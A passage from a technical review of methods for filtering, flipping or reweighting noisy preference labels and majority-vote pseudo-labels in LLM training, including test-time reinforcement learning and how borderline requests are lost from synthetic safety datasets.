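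Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no details about the products. The responses were usually generic or made up. Flipping the label can't repair a pair like this, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. This fits the benchmark's results, in which removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. However, a vague question can also produce real disagreement, because annotators may interpret the user's request differently.

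Yeh and Li also read 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH on which the committee and a single GPT-4o judge gave different verdicts. The two responses were usually of similar quality, and in some pairs both suggested harmful behaviour. They argue that the committee is more likely than a single judge to remove such pairs because they get mixed votes. But their voting rule makes removal less likely. A single judge that picks at random rejects half of these labels, while a majority of six independent judges doing the same rejects only 34%. Correlated votes could raise that to at most 50%, so the committee's advantage over GPT-4o must have another cause.

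### The low score on PKU-SafeRLHF

The unanimous rule removes only a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes. If removing those pairs helps, the unanimous rule's score on PKU-SafeRLHF should fall between the uncleaned score of 6.32 and the majority rule's 8.48, but it was 3.27. The two additional reward models also scored this version well below the uncleaned one, so the low score isn't specific to one reward model.

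The effect could be real, since the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, and removing certain pairs could upset the balance between them. But the majority rule removes those same pairs and more, so removing the additional pairs would have to more than cancel the damage. An unstable training run or a mix-up between data files seems more likely. Yeh and Li do not explain the score or report any repeated runs.

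If chance can move a score by three points, the 2.16-point gain from majority removal on the same dataset is also less certain. But majority removal beat no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF in 11 of the 12 combinations of base model and training algorithm tested. Retraining the unanimous version from several random starting points would show whether the 3.27 figure was due to chance.

### People's verdicts on kept and flipped labels

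Liu and colleagues asked people directly whether a filter had made the right decisions. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models called Skywork-Reward-V2. In the large-scale stage, two reward models helped decide which labels to keep and which to flip. One had learned only from labels that people had verified, and the other from LLM labels guided by similar human-verified examples. People then judged random samples of the decisions:

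| Reward models used for filtering | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| That model plus the LLM-guided one | 86% | 92% |

By this measure, 40% of the labels that the older models flipped would be wrong. Yeh and Li's committee included a version of one of these models, which may help explain why flipping did so badly there. Better filters can make flipping worthwhile. After eight rounds of curation with human guidance, adding flipped pairs raised the average benchmark score from 79.0 to 83.0. Without human guidance, adding them raised it only from 74.2 to 74.5. The score for uncleaned data was 72.2.

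How annotators checked the labels also mattered. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and LLMs to check facts and code. Some pairs therefore needed more information to label, and filtering them out would only have hidden the problem.

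Liu and colleagues do not say how many pairs people checked. Some of the labels that reviewers reject will be on pairs that people disagree about, so 86% agreement does not mean that 14% of the kept labels are wrong.

### Filtering pairs that a model finds difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that even correctly labelled pairs can harm a model if they are too difficult for it. They split the data in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure its loss on the other half. After three random splits, every pair has three losses from models that did not train on it, and the average is its difficulty. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

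$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to a response after and before DPO, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If training raised the probability of the chosen response much more than that of the rejected one, $m$ is large and the loss is small. A loss of 0.13 corresponds to $m = 2$, 0.69 to $m = 0$, and 2.13 to $m = -2$. A high loss means that the pair's label contradicts what the model learned from other pairs.

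Across four models on UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. Gao and colleagues built a method that trains on the easier half of the data, in order of difficulty. On a standard test, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Longer answers accounted for some of the increase, and after a correction for length the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points.

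To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, the researchers flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But the test can't rule out contested pairs as the cause. If people are evenly split on those pairs, about half the labels go against any one person's view both before and after the flip. Similarly, if half the labels are wrong, about half will still be wrong after the flip.

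The results for different model sizes support their explanation better. The best share of the data to train on was about 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Larger models may be able to learn from harder pairs that are correctly labelled, but they should not benefit from wrong labels. They may also tolerate a few wrong labels better. The pairs near the cutoff included long sums and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, with correct labels that few competent people would dispute. Some of the hardest pairs were mislabelled.

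Removing difficult pairs can therefore weaken a model's skills. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on a set of school maths problems after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on the easier half of the pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall partly to missing maths examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gemma-2-9B, a slightly larger model, lost less than a percentage point.

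### Robust, non-robust and ambiguous pairs

*Two Minds Better Than One* groups preference pairs by their loss during reward model training. "Robust" pairs are the half with the lowest average loss, "non-robust" pairs are the half with the highest, and "ambiguous" pairs are the half whose loss varies most between passes through the data. The ambiguous group overlaps with the other two and is defined without human votes, so its pairs are "high-variability" examples in the sense used for data maps.

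Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a reward model on each group from Anthropic-HH and used it to train an LLM. GPT-4 then compared the LLM's responses with reference responses.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: wins, losses | Harmlessness: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7%, 21.6% | 64.3%, 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0%, 25.0% | 40.3%, 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3%, 30.0% | 34.0%, 20.0% |
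| Ambiguous half | 25.3%, 47.4% | 23.3%, 18.0% |

The robust half beat the full dataset, and the most variable half did worst on balance. Swayamdipta and colleagues found the opposite, that high-variability examples helped most. Noisy labels could explain the difference. In one non-robust pair, the chosen response explains how to steal a neighbour's jewellery and the rejected one declines. Some ambiguous pairs are hard to choose between, such as two reasonable sets of instructions for making pizza. A single label on the pizza pair carries little information about quality, whereas a correct label on a difficult inference question can teach a model a lot.

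The same paper warns against letting a reward model choose its own training data, because the model tends to keep pairs that fit its existing errors. In the proposed alternative, two reward models train together, and each selects low-loss pairs for the other. With about 20% of each batch removed, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.5% to 77.6%, compared with 71.2% for a single model that filtered its own data. RewardBench consists of pairs with verifiable answers, so it doesn't measure how filtering affected the model's judgement on pairs like the pizza recipes.

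### Conflicts between criteria

A pair can also be difficult to label because one response is better in one respect and worse in another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, built a filter based on such conflicts. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and these explicitly conflict in nearly 30% of its pairs. The researchers labeled each pair on only one criterion and trained a small reward model for each criterion. They then kept the pairs whose labels were most strongly supported by the models for the other criteria.

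This study includes the comparison with random removal that PrefCleanBench lacks:

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| All pairs | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| 30% with the least conflict | 21.0% | 26.1% |
| All pairs, adjusted for conflict | 19.4% | 24.7% |

Removing random pairs made little difference, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs. Training only on the most contested pairs made the model worse than it had been before preference training. This strongly supports treating those labels differently from ordinary ones.

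The method in the last row keeps every pair but uses the same measure of conflict to reduce the influence of conflicting pairs during training. It achieved most of the filter's gain, and the two methods practically tied in direct comparisons on five other test sets, which weakens the case for deletion. However, it needed about twice as much computing time as the filter, so a developer with a tight budget might still choose to filter.

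### Why people prefer different responses

The filters above measure a model's uncertainty or a conflict between criteria. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement among people. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

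They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
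| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors in a response contributed to only a minority of the disagreements, and even these disagreements may not have been annotation mistakes, since two people can notice the same error and weigh it differently. Most of the rest came from personal taste or an unclear request. Removing every contested pair from MultiPref would discard well over a third of the data, mainly because some people like longer or differently formatted answers.

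The refusal figures are smaller but may matter more, because these pairs affect how a model responds to borderline requests. The figures also differ greatly between the two datasets, so a filter's effect on refusals depends heavily on which prompts the developer collected.

The usual public version of HelpSteer2 lacks the most contested pairs because its creators left out examples with high disagreement. Yeh and Li's version comes from the same collection, so PrefCleanBench's results for HelpSteer2 probably reflect a second round of filtering. This could be one reason cleaning helped less there.

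### How reward models and judges score split pairs

When people split over two responses, an ideal reward model would give both similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and found that the models usually did not do this. In a model trained on averaged ratings from a five-point scale, the two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When annotators disagreed strongly, the difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for a clear preference than to the figure for a tie.

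On MultiPref, training on every annotator's vote lowered a standard reward model's average confidence on agreed preferences from 79% to 67%, but the model still could not identify the pairs that divided annotators. Guessing would rank a split pair as more divisive than an agreed one 50% of the time. The standard models did so 44% to 49% of the time, whether they had learned from individual votes or from combined labels.

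Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response were better at identifying split pairs than models that predict a single score. If a response has a high average and a wide spread, some people will probably dislike it. The best models of this kind identified split pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, they predicted preferences about as accurately as the best standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). The detection rates are modest, but the experiment shows that contested pairs contain information that a single score discards.

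An LLM judge tested on MultiPref also picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used such a judge to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data would be measuring the judge's own preference on the disputed pairs.

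This also limits the evidence for filtering, because the studies that favoured it relied mainly on LLM judges or reward models. None reported separate human verdicts on prompts where people want different answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the predicted spread to find contested pairs, which a developer could then remove or handle separately. They also recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests that use LLM judges, because those tests penalise models that follow a consistent policy of refusing or asking for clarification.

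## Self-training on majority-voted answers

A developer who has questions but no answer key can sample many answers to each question from a model, take the most common one as the label, and train the model to produce it. This is called a pseudo-label because a model generated it but the developer treats it as true during training. The votes here come from one model's repeated answers instead of from separate judges. Most of the questions are mathematical and have one right answer, so a split vote usually means that the question is hard, whereas a split vote on a preference pair often means that people want different things.

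### From voting to training

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the majority vote as a way to answer questions, without any training. In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When PaLM-540B, a Google model, chose the most likely next word at every step, it answered 40 miles. Two sampled responses gave the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both end sections from 60 and the other by first calculating that the second stop came at mile 45.

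Correct lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. Taking the majority answer from 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more of the samples agreed. Wang and colleagues suggested using the votes to make training data, and Huang and colleagues soon did so by fine-tuning a model on whichever of its own responses reached the majority answer.

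A model that learns this way seems unlikely to become more accurate than its own original vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, got past that limit with reinforcement learning. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
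3. From the 64 responses, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model votes again the next time the question comes up.

Training repeats the majority vote as the model changes, so the labels can improve. On AMC, a set of competition questions, a small model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the harder AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised accuracy on the others. However, the larger model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

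Some of the improvement may have little to do with better reasoning. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the small model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 600. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have improved partly by learning to finish within the limit. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and warnings that models may have memorised benchmark questions.

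### What a split vote means when one answer is right

Mathematics questions are rarely ambiguous, even when a model's sampled answers disagree. If 64 samples produce 20 different answers, at least 19 of those answers are wrong. The disagreement is not a difference of opinion worth preserving, and a soft label that assigns 70% to one answer and 30% to another would train the model to give a wrong answer at least 30% of the time. An agreement filter removes difficult questions here, including some for which a minority answer was correct.

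On hard questions, the answer that loses the vote is quite often correct. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority, so voting undervalues them. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the theoretical point that reducing dozens of responses to one label can only lose information about which responses deserve a reward.

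A vote can also split because a program counts different versions of the same answer separately. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, where correct responses gave the same quantity to different precision or in equivalent forms. Better answer matching would fix this without filtering.

### Errors that more samples cannot fix

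The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues separates two ways for a majority to be wrong, in the simple case of two possible answers. The model may favour the wrong answer, or it may favour the right one but produce an unlucky sample. Let $B$ be 1 if the model favours the wrong answer and 0 if it favours the right one. Let $V$ be the chance that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the answer the model favours. The chance of a wrong label is then

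$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

If the model favours the right answer, only bad luck makes the label wrong. If it favours the wrong answer, only luck makes the label right. Luck matters less as the number of samples grows, because

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a single sample is right. More samples therefore bring $U$ closer to $B$, which is an improvement only when $B$ is 0. Ordinary binomial arithmetic gives the chance of a correct majority:

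| Chance that each sample is right | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 65 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 95% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 5% |

Suppose 70% of a dataset's questions match the top row and 30% match the bottom row. With five samples per question, about 57% of the labels are correct. With 65 samples, about 68% are correct, and taking more samples can't raise this above 70%.

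An agreement filter can't help with the remaining 30%. With many samples, questions in both rows produce votes of about 60 to 40, so the vote count can't distinguish a right majority from a wrong one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer generally cannot identify wrong majorities without outside information. Separate judges might at least make different mistakes, although LLM judges often make the same ones.

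When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most common to win the vote. A model that is right 30% of the time will get the correct label from a large sample if its mistakes are scattered, but the wrong label if it makes one particular mistake 35% of the time. The experiments include such questions, which the proofs don't cover. When the researchers increased the samples per AMC question from 16 to 32 and then 64, the labels varied less and training became more stable. This fits the analysis, which predicts that a larger sample is less likely to miss the model's most common answer by chance.

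### Why learning depends on the questions that split the vote

If split votes are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to train only on questions with strong agreement. But the usual training algorithm learns nothing from a unanimous group. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which TTRL uses, compares each response with the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ from each reward $R_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

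$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The result, called the advantage, is the weight of that response in the update. A positive weight makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every response matches the label, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero.

Yan and colleagues work out the weights for a split group. If a fraction $f$ of the responses match the label and get a reward of 1, the average reward is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. A matching response therefore gets the weight

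$$A^+ = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

By the same steps, a response that doesn't match gets $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$.

| Fraction matching the label | Weight of each matching response | Weight of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | none left |

When only a tenth of the responses agree, each one that agrees gets three times the weight it would in an even split. Yan and colleagues argue that a weak majority can therefore push a model quickly towards a wrong answer. The effect of a whole question is smaller, because fewer responses get this large weight. Multiplying the weight by the share of responses that agree, $f$, gives a total push of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ towards the label, which is 0.3 for $f = 0.1$, 0.5 for an even split and 0.3 for $f = 0.9$. A question with 10% agreement therefore still moves the model as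 far as one with 90% agreement, although its label is much more likely to be wrong.

Zuo and colleagues argue that TTRL works despite many wrong labels because most of the rewards are still correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, but the most common answer, 3, becomes the label. A response of 5 gets a reward of 0, as it would have with the correct label. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were initially right, but 92% of the rewards were. The most common answer received only 16.6% of the votes on average, so a wrong label usually rewarded few responses.

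The 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is, because it counts all rewards equally. If a sixth of the responses match a wrong label, each of them has five times the weight of any other response, so half of the total weight goes to making the wrong answer more likely. The other half still helps somewhat, because it makes the other answers less likely, and most of those are also wrong.

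### Collapse onto wrong answers

If the majority is wrong, rewarding it makes the same wrong answer more common in the next vote. In 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8% accuracy on AIME 2025. During training, the share of its responses that agreed with the majority rose almost to 100%, while the accuracy of its majority-voted labels stayed close to zero. Its test accuracy eventually fell to zero. TTRL collapsed in three of the study's 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In another, the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

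Average accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse at many individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question while training three models. Overall, 44.5% of the questions were solvable before training and stayed solvable, the models got worse at 21.6%, and 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the questions, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

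Comparing 21.6% with 0.7% is somewhat unfair to TTRL, because the comparison doesn't count as learning any improvement on questions the model could already sometimes solve. The damage also depends on the model and the training method. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, got worse on only 0.8% of MATH-500 questions. In a MATH-500 run by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still solved about 90% of the questions that its original majority vote had answered correctly.

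The most important finding for agreement filters is that majority answers can become less accurate as they settle. Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these questions, but by the final third it won almost none. While the majority answer was still changing from step to step, 41.1% of samples were correct, compared with only 3.3% once it had settled. A filter that required agreement would have rejected these questions when their labels were often right and accepted them when their labels were nearly always wrong.

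### Four ways to handle a split vote

Researchers have tried several alternatives to rewarding every majority equally. Each row of this table compares training with and without one of them. The models differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row, or between the first two rows, are meaningful.

| Treatment of split votes | Study | AMC: without, with | AIME: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
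| Give no reward below a threshold | Yan and colleagues | 39.4%, 37.7% | 2.6%, 1.2% |
| Give no positive reward below a threshold, but penalise unlikely answers | Yan and colleagues | 39.4%, 41.5% | 2.6%, 8.4% |
| Make smaller updates when agreement is low | Wang and colleagues | 42.0%, 45.8% | not tested |
| Make smaller updates when the majority keeps changing | Lin and colleagues | 52.4%, 52.6% | 15.6%, 23.3% |
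| Give extra votes to answers that pass a tool check | Liao and colleagues | 48.9%, 50.9% | 15.8%, 20.8% |

The largest gains in the table amount to about three of AMC's 83 questions and just over two of the 30 questions in each year's AIME. The researchers averaged several responses per question, which makes the scores more precise but does not remove differences between training runs.

Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 samples, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. The first row of the table comes from a version of their method that mostly discards questions that don't meet both conditions, keeping only a small penalty for uncertain responses. It did worse than rewarding every majority, and its AIME score was below the untrained model's 1.9%. All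 the AIME scores in that comparison are equivalent to less than one correct answer, so the AMC result is more informative, though the difference there is only about one and a half questions.

**Learning from negative labels.** The full method also uses the questions below the threshold. When votes are scattered, the right answer is hard to identify, but answers that are probably wrong are easy to find. The method penalises an answer if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was more uncertain than average while writing the responses that led to it. The uncertainty test protects rare answers that the model reached confidently. During training on AMC, nearly all the penalised answers were wrong.

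The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% across five benchmarks with this method and 41.6% with TTRL. Most of that advantage came from Minerva, where TTRL peaked at 14.5% before deteriorating and the new method reached 41.6%. Without Minerva, the average gain was under three points. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse than TTRL on Minerva, at 29.5% against 31.6%. Yan and colleagues think its votes were often too scattered to meet the thresholds, which left it with too few positive rewards.

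They also measured whether training on AIME 2025 reduced the variety of a model's answers to other questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 67.5% of AMC questions at least once in 16 tries. TTRL reduced this to 54.2%, though it raised single-try accuracy from 23.2% to 27.3%. With the thresholds and negative labels, single-try accuracy was 27.5% and the model solved 60.2% of questions at least once in 16 tries, so these changes prevented less than half of the drop from 67.5%.

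**Weighting by reliability.** The method from Wang and colleagues keeps every question that has at least two different answers. It pairs responses that gave the chosen answer with responses that didn't, and trains on the pairs with a version of DPO. When agreement is low, it concentrates on pairs where the model already favours the chosen answer, which produce only small changes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons: 18 outright wins, four ties, and two cases in which every method collapsed.

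Lin and colleagues identify unreliable labels by changes in the majority answer, not by the size of the majority. Their full method also gives small rewards to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and sometimes skips questions on which the model has settled after a period of change. It reduced the share of questions on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The model's average score was 29.2%, slightly below the 29.6% it reached with the method in Wang's *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which divides the responses into subgroups and takes a separate vote in each. (Wu, Tan and colleagues have a paper with the same title.) Lin and colleagues' method had the higher average for the other two models.

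Weighting reduces the harm from unlucky samples and unstable votes, but it still relies on the model's own answers. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, agreement is high and the label is stable, so that answer can get full weight.

Checking responses with a tool can correct a consistent mistake because it adds information from outside the vote. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second model turns each response's calculations into a short computer program, runs it, and compares the output with the response's answer. A response that passes gets five votes instead of one. Suppose a wrong answer has 30 responses, two of which pass by mistake, and the correct answer has 12, eight of which pass. The correct answer wins by 44 votes (4 + 40) to 38 (28 + 10).

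The checks changed the label on 5% of AIME 2024 questions, 11% of AMC questions and 13% of MATH-500 questions. Accuracy was higher with the checks than with TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The clearest gain came on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. TTRL lowered a model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

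Discarding every response that fails the check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that pass. The small model that wrote the programs judged only 73.2% of responses correctly, so a strict filter would discard many good responses and keep some bad ones. Tool checks also work only on questions whose answers a program can test, which rules out most of the contested examples in preference and safety data.

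### What discarding hard questions costs

A gentler form of filtering drops questions with almost complete agreement as well as those with very little. Under GRPO, dropping unanimous questions loses no training signal, because their sampled answers all get the same reward and so have zero advantage. The lower limit on agreement is harder to set, because the questions below it have the least reliable labels but may also be the most useful for training.

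In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) measured how much a model can learn from hard questions when their labels are correct. They estimated each question's difficulty from a model's success rate over five or ten tries, then used GRPO to train the model on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the questions, or on a random tenth. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K and on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them.

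| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of questions worked best every time. On GSM8K, training on the easiest tenth, which is roughly what a very strict agreement filter would keep, gained 21 to 27 points less than training on a random tenth. The likely reason is that, under GRPO's formula, a question gives no learning signal when its responses are all right or all wrong. When Qwen3-4B trained on the easiest GSM8K questions, only 3.7% of training steps had a mixture of right and wrong responses, compared with 34.1%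 for the hardest questions. The gap between selections was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that still got many of the "easy" questions wrong.

The size of these gains is a little suspicious. A gain of 34 points means Qwen3-4B started at 66% or lower on GSM8K, while PaLM reached 74% with voting in 2022. Some of the questions may have seemed hard because the model failed to state its answer in the expected format, and the format would be easy to learn.

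In the table, the middle tenth beat the random tenth only for Llama-3.1-8B, and by less than a tenth of a point. This is evidence against a narrow band, but other evidence favours medium difficulty. Pikus and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues, who chose moderately difficult questions during training and reused recent responses, which together cut the time needed to reach a given score by 25% to 65%. Sun and colleagues updated their choice as the model improved, whereas Pikus and colleagues fixed theirs at the start, so a question that began at medium difficulty could soon become too easy for the model to learn from.

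Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard examples helps models solve much harder, unfamiliar problems, but their evidence for this is weak. They tested Qwen3-4B on 15 AIME 2025 questions, with eight tries at each. The untrained model solved five, and the model trained on the hardest questions solved six, a gain of only one question. Training on easy or random questions left the score at five, and training on those of medium difficulty lowered it to four.

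Pikus and colleagues used the correct answers, so none of these results shows that a developer should train on hard questions with voted labels. A model is usually wrong on the hardest questions, so a vote will often choose a wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, using voted labels. Its accuracy started at 26% on the easiest level and 22% on the hardest, but it gained 45 points on the easiest and only 17 on the hardest. Hard questions may be slower to learn, but wrong labels probably explain part of the difference. If a developer can afford correct answers for only some of the questions, the ones that split the vote are good ones to choose.

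## How borderline requests drop out of safety datasets

No program can check whether an AI system should have answered a request, so safety datasets rely on agreement between evaluators. Agreement is weakest on borderline requests, which reasonable people disagree about answering, or which are acceptable or not depending on missing context. There are at least four types:

1. The knowledge has good and bad uses. Someone asks how a lock can open without its key, which interests both hobbyists and burglars.
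2. Authorization or context is missing. Someone asks how to get into a laptop without the password, and nothing shows whose laptop it is.
3. The topic is sensitive but the intent is harmless. A student asks what motivated the attacks of September 11, 2001.
4. Values differ. Someone wants a persuasive speech in favour of capital punishment.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write thousands of harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects or merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to "fire away with questions" in a debate. GPT-4 was asked for requests that a model should not reject, so the label was decided before each prompt was written. Most careful evaluators would agree that these requests deserve an answer, which makes them fairly easy to keep. A dataset can contain thousands of them and still have very few borderline requests, such as those about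 locks and laptops.

### One request in a synthetic pipeline

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, the Apple paper that uses a panel of LLM judges, shows that a borderline request can be lost at many points in a pipeline. Experts first wrote example requests by hand, paying particular attention to borderline cases. One example for the self-harm category is "Give me songs for when everything feels pointless and empty," which someone might send in a crisis or after a bad day at work.

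Ambiguity is first lost in labeling. The pipeline has only two labels, safe and unsafe, so a borderline request labeled unsafe becomes an example of unsafe content, with no record that it was a close call.

LLMs then wrote variations on the examples. One of the paper's prompts was for a music request that refers to the risky subject literally and in the most distressing or irresponsible way. Instructions like that turn a borderline example into clear-cut ones before any filter runs. The pipeline produced a million queries, half meant to be safe and half meant to be unsafe.

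Next, the judges' verdicts determine which examples are removed. Every example without a majority verdict is removed. For the rest, the outcome depends on the original label. An example labelled "unsafe" is removed if the judges don't call it unsafe, however unsure they are. The song request would therefore be removed if most judges took it for an ordinary request for sad music. An example labelled "safe" is removed only if the judges call it unsafe with confidence above a threshold.

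This difference changes the balance of labels on close calls. Suppose there are 200 requests, half labeled safe and half unsafe, that each judge is equally likely to call safe or unsafe, always with confidence below the threshold. With an odd number of judges, about 50 of the "unsafe" examples survive along with all 100 of the "safe" ones. A classifier trained on the survivors would learn that two-thirds of these requests are safe, although the judges favored neither label. The paper doesn't report how many judges it used or how many examples the judges removed.

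Two further filters can remove borderline requests that the judges keep. One compares each synthetic example with real examples of the same class and drops it if the similarity is below 0.60, which can remove unusual requests. The other drops examples that a trained model still gets badly wrong. In a related step, the researchers discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss before choosing hard ones for further training. A borderline request is likely to be among those discarded if similar requests carry the opposite label.

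The cleaning worked in the paper's own tests. Filtering by similarity raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Removing high-loss examples raised F1 on all four test sets, although the model got slightly worse at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones on two of them. But the tests also had only two labels, so they couldn't measure whether a model recognised borderline prompts.

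### Losses when the data includes responses

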